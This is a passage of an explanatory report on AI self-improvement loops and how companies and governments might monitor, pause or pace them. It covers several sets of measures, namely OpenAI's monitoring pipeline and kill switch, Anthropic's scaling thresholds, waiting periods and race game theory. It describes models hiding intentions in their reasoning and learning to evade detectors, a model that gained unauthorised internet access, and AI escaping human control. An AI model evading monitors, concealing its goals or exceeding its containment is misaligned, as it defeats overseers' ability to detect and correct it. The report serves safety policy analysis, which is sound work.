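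In a self-improvement loop, values must also last through later training. Values that carry over to a new situation might still wear away, as Phi-4's and Qwen3's refusals did under repeated self-distillation. A next experiment would be to put models trained with Kutasov and colleagues' methods through the same loop. If their values lasted longer than those of models with ordinary safety training, that would be direct evidence of durability.

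OpenAI's approach depends less on a model's values lasting, because it corrects them repeatedly. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI now applies its main alignment techniques at more stages of reinforcement learning. These include training models to be honest about what they have done and using graders that are better at detecting unsafe behaviour. OpenAI can therefore correct an error during a training run instead of after it. However, this works only if the graders detect the error, and a grader that shares the model's faults will reward them at every stage.

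### Reading a model's internal activity

Most tests look only at what a model does, but its written reasoning can give earlier warning. If a model writes that it intends to cheat, a monitor can catch the attempt before it succeeds. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, some of it by Anthropic, showing that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect a model's goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune that the company designs its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in their reasoning.

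The numbers inside the network are another source of evidence, since there is no obvious reason for a model to adjust them to look acceptable. Anthropic's interpretability team has found it difficult to explain completely how a model works, and in December it turned to safety research that could produce useful results within 18 months. Translating internal activity into ordinary text has been more successful. According to Lindsey, tools that do this are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic already runs on models in use, but they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

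OpenAI's monitoring system starts by checking the model's internal activity. Small detectors do this at every token the model produces and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. In the most serious cases, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert was a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

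The whole monitoring system uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors. A company that monitored everything on a fixed number of chips would have about 83 percent of its computing power left for research. That would slow the loop a little but wouldn't stop an acceleration.

A detector that checks every token can react long before the next generation of models is trained, but it looks for signs of particular kinds of misconduct, such as data theft or unauthorised access. A model that slightly prefers training text written in its own style would show none of these signs. Developers may also have to rebuild the detectors for each generation, because a new model can represent the same idea differently. And if they trained a model until its detectors stopped raising alarms, it might learn to evade the detectors rather than stop the misconduct.

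### Stopping

If a check finds something serious, a company needs to be able to stop the work. OpenAI has had to do so twice since the Hugging Face incident. In August 2026, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 20 September, a research model in training gained limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and someone stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

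OpenAI has since built a central system that can halt any model in its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, models stop producing output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and they also stop if the system breaks down. A short delay can still matter when many agents work at once. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on a single mathematical problem, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. If each agent produced 50 tokens a second, together they could produce another 17.5 million tokens before the halt took effect.

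The table compares these reaction times with a three-month generation, about the length of a large training run today, and a two-week generation, which a much faster loop might reach.

| Response | Time taken | Share of a three-month generation | Share of a two-week generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting output after an order | 35 seconds | 0.0005% | 0.003% |
| Alert and decision, at OpenAI's target times | 1 hour | 0.05% | 0.3% |
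| Stopping the September run | Just under 3 hours | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| September pause | 11 days | 12% | 79% |

Even the failed shutdown in September was quick compared with a generation. Diagnosing the fault, fixing it and testing the fix took longer, at 11 days, even though the cause was fairly clear. A gradual change in a model's goals would probably take longer still to diagnose, and it might never trigger the alarm that starts the process.

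A safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that an activity is safe enough to go ahead, can make a failure faster to diagnose. Safety cases are common in aviation and nuclear power. They state their assumptions, so people know where to look when something fails. OpenAI's case for the September run assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitors would notice if it did. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI acknowledging a gap in its network restrictions, so the first assumption was false. The monitors did notice, which limited the damage.

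OpenAI now thinks companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. But its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as a goal, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. Engineers can base the safety case for a new aircraft partly on decades of experience with similar ones. Developers of a new AI model have less relevant experience, and a fast feedback loop would leave them with even less, because each model would differ more from the ones they had studied.

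OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, combines these measures in three stages. During research, models train without live internet access, and the company keeps testing the barriers around them. According to 日本時事新聞, the document says OpenAI can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm at this stage. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) reports that OpenAI also cited the limits of its monitoring and of internet security. After a safety review, employees can use the model for ordinary work, and after another review the company can release it to the public.

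The move from research to staff use matters most for drift because it is the first point where an unnoticed fault could spread to the next generation. The model gains access to OpenAI's code and internal systems, so it can begin to contribute substantially to its successor. Isolation no longer offers much protection, and OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on monitoring. Before allowing staff use, the company tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors could detect it if it didn't. One test replays records of real coding work to see how the new model would act. These tests serve as a gate and have all the weaknesses of one.

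A compulsory review can't fall behind the loop as a monitor can, because the next stage doesn't begin until the review ends. In Ord's terms, it sets a minimum generation time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But OpenAI decides how much evidence is enough. The Safety Advisory Group, which can examine these decisions, is internal, and the committee that oversees them is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

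Companies also disagree about when to pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards prevent the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. Axios noted that neither company was stopping development altogether. A company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up, so the longer pauses that gradual drift might require are the hardest to choose.

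## How could companies and governments slow or stop the loop?

A company can slow its own loop at any time by delaying a training run or keeping a new model out of its research. But if its rivals carry on, it may lose its lead without making anyone much safer. Company policies, waiting periods, laws and international agreements all have to deal with this problem.

### Company thresholds

Anthropic has promised extra precautions once AI speeds up the company's research past a certain point. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which is voluntary and has been in force since July, gives two ways of reaching that point, one of which is having models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

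The other is "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each used to triple every year, for a combined ninefold gain, the doubled rate would be an 81-fold gain a year.

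The July version excludes cases where AI contributes a great deal but only offsets a decline in other sources of progress, so the overall pace stays steady. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue without ever accelerating. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and admits that this point has been hard to define.

Anthropic's view of whether it had crossed the threshold changed within days. On 2 November 2026, it wrote in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the definition. Four days later, Cotra argued that, judging by METR's findings on the company's pace, it already had. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed on 10 November, in an amendment saying it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". Anthropic based this determination on its overall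 rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had concluded that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

According to Zinner, METR thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the same threshold months earlier, by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations thought it probably hadn't. Anthropic also disclosed that it had once noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. Counting expected progress helps reveal an acceleration sooner, because benchmark scores rise only after the research behind them is finished. But Anthropic has kept some of its forecasts secret, so outsiders can't judge whether its expectations are reasonable.

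Anthropic doesn't have to slow down after crossing the threshold, but it must pursue ambitious security research, test its models' alignment systematically, and become better at finding holes in its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that Anthropic achieved the last of these goals in October for its safeguards against biological weapons. The company must also log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for threats, including misbehaviour by AI systems. This measure is the most relevant to goal drift, since the logs should show when a system has changed the data or graders used to train its successor. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, which analyses an earlier version of the policy, describes the obligation as a commitment to pursue these goals, and Anthropic says the goals are not hard commitments.

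The policy also requires an outside review of the company's risk report if Anthropic withholds important parts of it from the public. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their disagreements. They can't stop a model, though. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, but Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether to go ahead. Reports also come out only every three to six months, so if a generation of models took one month, three to six generations could pass between them. Anthropic must publish an extra analysis within 30 days if it decides that a model in internal use is significantly riskier than earlier ones.

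Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that until February 2026 Anthropic had pledged to stop training any model that reached certain thresholds unless it could be sure the model would be safe. Anthropic argues that if careful companies stop and others don't, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead, or if it falls short of competitors who all have strong safety measures. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when a race is most dangerous. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but would decide at the time.

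OpenAI set a higher threshold in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, and a company could pass Anthropic's long before reaching it. The "Critical" level for self-improvement required either a superhuman research agent or a pace of development, sustained for several months, that produced a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI said it would halt further development at that level until it had worked out adequate safeguards, whereas Anthropic's policy doesn't include a halt. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 referred to progress substantially faster than historical rates, without giving a number, and separately to a model that could, at a similar cost, do all the work of any Google team improving AI.

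Anthropic may amend its policy to keep people in control of developing its leading models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report on the 2 November filing. The company also said it did not intend to let Claude design its successors entirely by itself without effective human oversight. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed the July version as its current policy.

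### A minimum time between generations

Calls to slow the loop came from inside the AI industry in 2026. In June, Anthropic asked AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

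*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into an outline for legislation in November. The outline includes risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and broader control over the pace of AI. Under the speed limit, as quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future leading models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

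This sets a minimum time for each generation, because a new model can't help develop its successor until the wait is over, however quickly AI does the research and training. The table shows how long each cycle of the loop takes if nothing else changes.

| Trip without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 194 days | 240 days | 270 days |
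| 60 days | 74 days | 120 days | 150 days |
| 10 days | 24 days | 70 days | 100 days |

A 90-day wait would lengthen a 180-day trip around the loop to 270 days and a ten-day trip to 100 days. The rule would cause relatively little delay while the loop is slow and slow it most when it is fast. Like a minimum training time, it would rule out singular growth, but each improvement could still be larger than the last. People and older models would also continue their research during the wait.

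A wait also gives people time to find faults before an AI model can pass them on. At the rate assumed in the earlier model of goal drift, they would catch about 5 percent of faults in 14 days, 20 percent in 60 days and 29 percent in 90 days. They would need to catch 17 percent to stop drift from compounding, so by those invented numbers, a very short wait might achieve little by itself.

The rule would need a careful definition of "significantly more capable". A company could release five upgrades that each improved a model by 5 percent, for a total gain of 28 percent, and argue that none of them was significant. Comparing each model with the last one that had completed a waiting period would close this loophole.

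Anthropic has adopted a shorter version on its own. It will wait 14 days before using any frontier-advancing model to improve later ones, and may lengthen the wait over time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no safety incident prompted the delay, and that it let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring and fix more than 18,000 security issues. This suggests that a company can use the extra time well, although fixing security issues doesn't show whether a model's goals have changed.

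Häggström considers a 14-day wait per generation hopelessly inadequate. If AI needs six more generations to escape human control, and all progress stops during each wait, the policy delays the escape by 84 days. By the same calculation, the waits that Amodei wants governments to require would delay it by 12 to 18 months. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do.

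Amodei considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first, its benefits are large, and he believes that people can build it safely. The benefits are a serious objection to any delay. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Many people could therefore die because of a year's delay. But the benefits would still arrive afterwards, and people might never recover from losing control of AI. How much delay is worthwhile depends on how likely people are to lose control and how much the extra time would reduce that risk.

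A fixed wait also ends whether or not anyone has shown that the model is safe. The alternative is to set conditions for going ahead, but experts find it hard to agree on them. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which starting RSI would make sense. Its suggestions ranged from fixing computer security to deeply understanding how to align more advanced AI. Conitzer thinks the group disagreed because its members were imagining very different outcomes. A time limit is cruder, but companies can adopt one before experts agree on conditions.

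### Reporting rules and legal limits

Governments need to observe the loop to control it, but companies use their most important models internally before anyone else can. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules in California, New York and the European Union either cover companies' internal AI research inadequately or don't specify what to measure. California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to send summaries of their assessments to the state. But a company could comply without disclosing how much of its research is done by AI or how fast its algorithms are improving.

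Chan and colleagues want standard reports to governments and outside auditors. Some of the data would help estimate whether an intelligence explosion is likely, such as how a company divides its research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Other data, including the share of research contributions that come from AI, would help detect one as it begins. Companies would also report how they decide to give AI systems more of the work, how they supervise those systems, and what has gone wrong. Auditors could go further by testing models before internal use or by working permanently inside companies, as US government inspectors do at nuclear power plants.

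The next step would be to limit what companies may do. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider allowing continued development only if companies adopt safeguards, such as close monitoring of automated research, or limit how much capabilities increase in a given period. Suppose a law allowed a gain of 20 points a year on a capability index. Anthropic, which recently gained about 29 points a year, would have to spread a year of progress over about 17 months. Unlike a waiting period, such a limit would control the size of each improvement.

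A limit on capability growth would be harder to check than a waiting period. Tests stop showing gains once models score near the maximum, and a company might make a model score low to stay under the limit. A general index might also miss faster growth that is confined to AI research ability. The limit would have to cover unreleased models too, since the company uses those to build their successors.

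Some of these ideas have reached the US Congress. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None is law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A release requirement alone would not cover a company that uses an unreleased model to build its successor.

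Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, enough time for six generations of AI at three months each. Chan and colleagues argue that governments should prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than ordinary policymaking. They also want governments to become quicker and more resilient, for instance through emergency plans and the careful use of AI in public administration. These changes would make the loop less dangerous at any given speed, though they wouldn't slow it.

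Critics suspect that leading companies support such rules to protect their own position. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The suspicion is reasonable, since a large company can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than a new competitor can. The usual answer is to apply the strictest rules only to the most capable systems, as Chan and colleagues suggest. The leading companies would then bear most of the burden and smaller ones could catch up, but a challenger would face the full cost just as it began to compete with the leaders.

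Governments could also abuse these powers. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules could let a government slow research at every company except one it favours. Amodei's proposal carries some of this risk because an agency could lengthen the wait. A law could require any extension to apply equally to all models above a given level of ability. That would limit favouritism, but it would also make it harder for the agency to hold back one company with unusually poor safeguards.

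### Would rivals hold back?

People often describe the race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither went ahead. Conitzer tested this with a game in which two players each choose whether to start RSI. A player gains 1 from starting and nothing from the other player's start. Each start causes expected damage r to both players.

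If the risks add up, two starts cause damage of 2r to each player. With r = 3/4, a player receives:

| | Rival starts | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Player starts | −1/2 | 1/4 |
| Player holds back | −3/4 | 0 |

Starting is better by 1/4 whatever the other player does, so both players start and end up with −1/2, although each would have had 0 if neither had started. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. At r = 1/4, both still start, but each gains 1/2, so there is no dilemma. At r = 3/2, a player who starts always loses more than it gains, so even a purely self-interested player has no reason to start.

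The risks might not add up. Perhaps RSI either leads to disaster no matter who starts it or is safe for everyone, and nobody knows which. A second start then adds no danger. With r = 3/2, the payoffs become:

| | Rival starts | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Player starts | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Player holds back | −3/2 | 0 |

The player should now hold back if the rival does, but might as well start if the rival starts, since the danger is already there. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone, but if one neighbour does so anyway, the other is no safer for not lighting any.

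Conitzer expects the truth to lie between these extremes. The table adds an intermediate case, in which a second start causes half as much extra damage as the first.

| Damage, r | Risks add up | Second start adds half | Fully shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Both gain | Both gain | Both gain |
| 3/4 | Prisoner's Dilemma | Prisoner's Dilemma | Both gain |
| 3/2 | Starting harms oneself | Coordination problem | Coordination problem |
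| 3 | Starting harms oneself | Starting harms oneself | Coordination problem |

A coordination problem is easier to solve than a Prisoner's Dilemma, because neither player wants to break an agreement that the other is keeping. In the shared-risk game with r = 3/2, starting always yields −1/2, while holding back yields −3/2 times the chance that the rival starts. A player should therefore hold back if that chance is below one in three, so companies would need good evidence of each other's restraint but not complete trust. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, trust isn't enough, because each player gains 1/4 by cheating even if it is certain that the other will comply. If inspectors caught half of all cheats, the penalty would have to exceed 1/2 to deter cheating.

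The game assumes that both players agree on the risk. If one player thinks r is 1/4, it will start whatever the other does. A rival who thinks r is 3/2, and believes the risk is shared, will then start too. A single optimist can therefore set off a race that a more worried competitor would rather avoid. Better evidence about the danger could help as much as a promise to hold back.

Conitzer finds it odd that both players could end up starting in the shared-risk game, when doing nothing seems the natural default. This is probably because companies are used to everyone pushing ahead with less dangerous AI, so they expect the same here. Automation also increases gradually, so there is no single decision to start. Conitzer notes that people could create one by defining a clear red line. A waiting period would partly do this, because everyone would know what counts as breaking it.

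### What rivals could verify

A rule against using a new model for research is hard to check from outside. Large training runs need data centres full of chips, which take a long time to build and use a lot of power. But a company that broke a waiting period would only have to run an existing model on computers it already owned. With a 14-day wait, the violation could be over before anyone had reason to investigate.

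Someone inside the company could check its records of which models did what. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, and they could inspect the logs it has promised to keep. An evaluator could tell a rival whether the company had respected the wait without revealing how its models work. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that a company will sometimes let outsiders see highly sensitive data. But Anthropic agreed to that assessment, and a company that meant to cheat might refuse access or keep false records.

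Checks between countries would be harder, because the United States and China may not trust the same inspectors. *Verifying international agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes several independent methods, including security features built into AI chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. Some of this technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been seriously tested. Chan and colleagues recommend funding research on it now, and giving governments ways to pause particular AI research workloads in data centres. They also suggest that countries begin by sharing information about incidents. Amodei welcomes a US plan for an incident hotline with China, but also wants to keep restricting chip exports to China.

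Monitoring only the largest data centres would become less effective over time. If training efficiency keeps doubling every 4.5 months, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today could be trained just as quickly with about 16,000 chips in a year and 2,500 in two years. Inspectors would have to watch more and smaller sites, and the number would grow faster if AI sped up improvements in algorithms. A short pause is therefore much easier to enforce than a long one, unless the agreement also slows research on algorithms, which needs fewer chips and is easier to hide.
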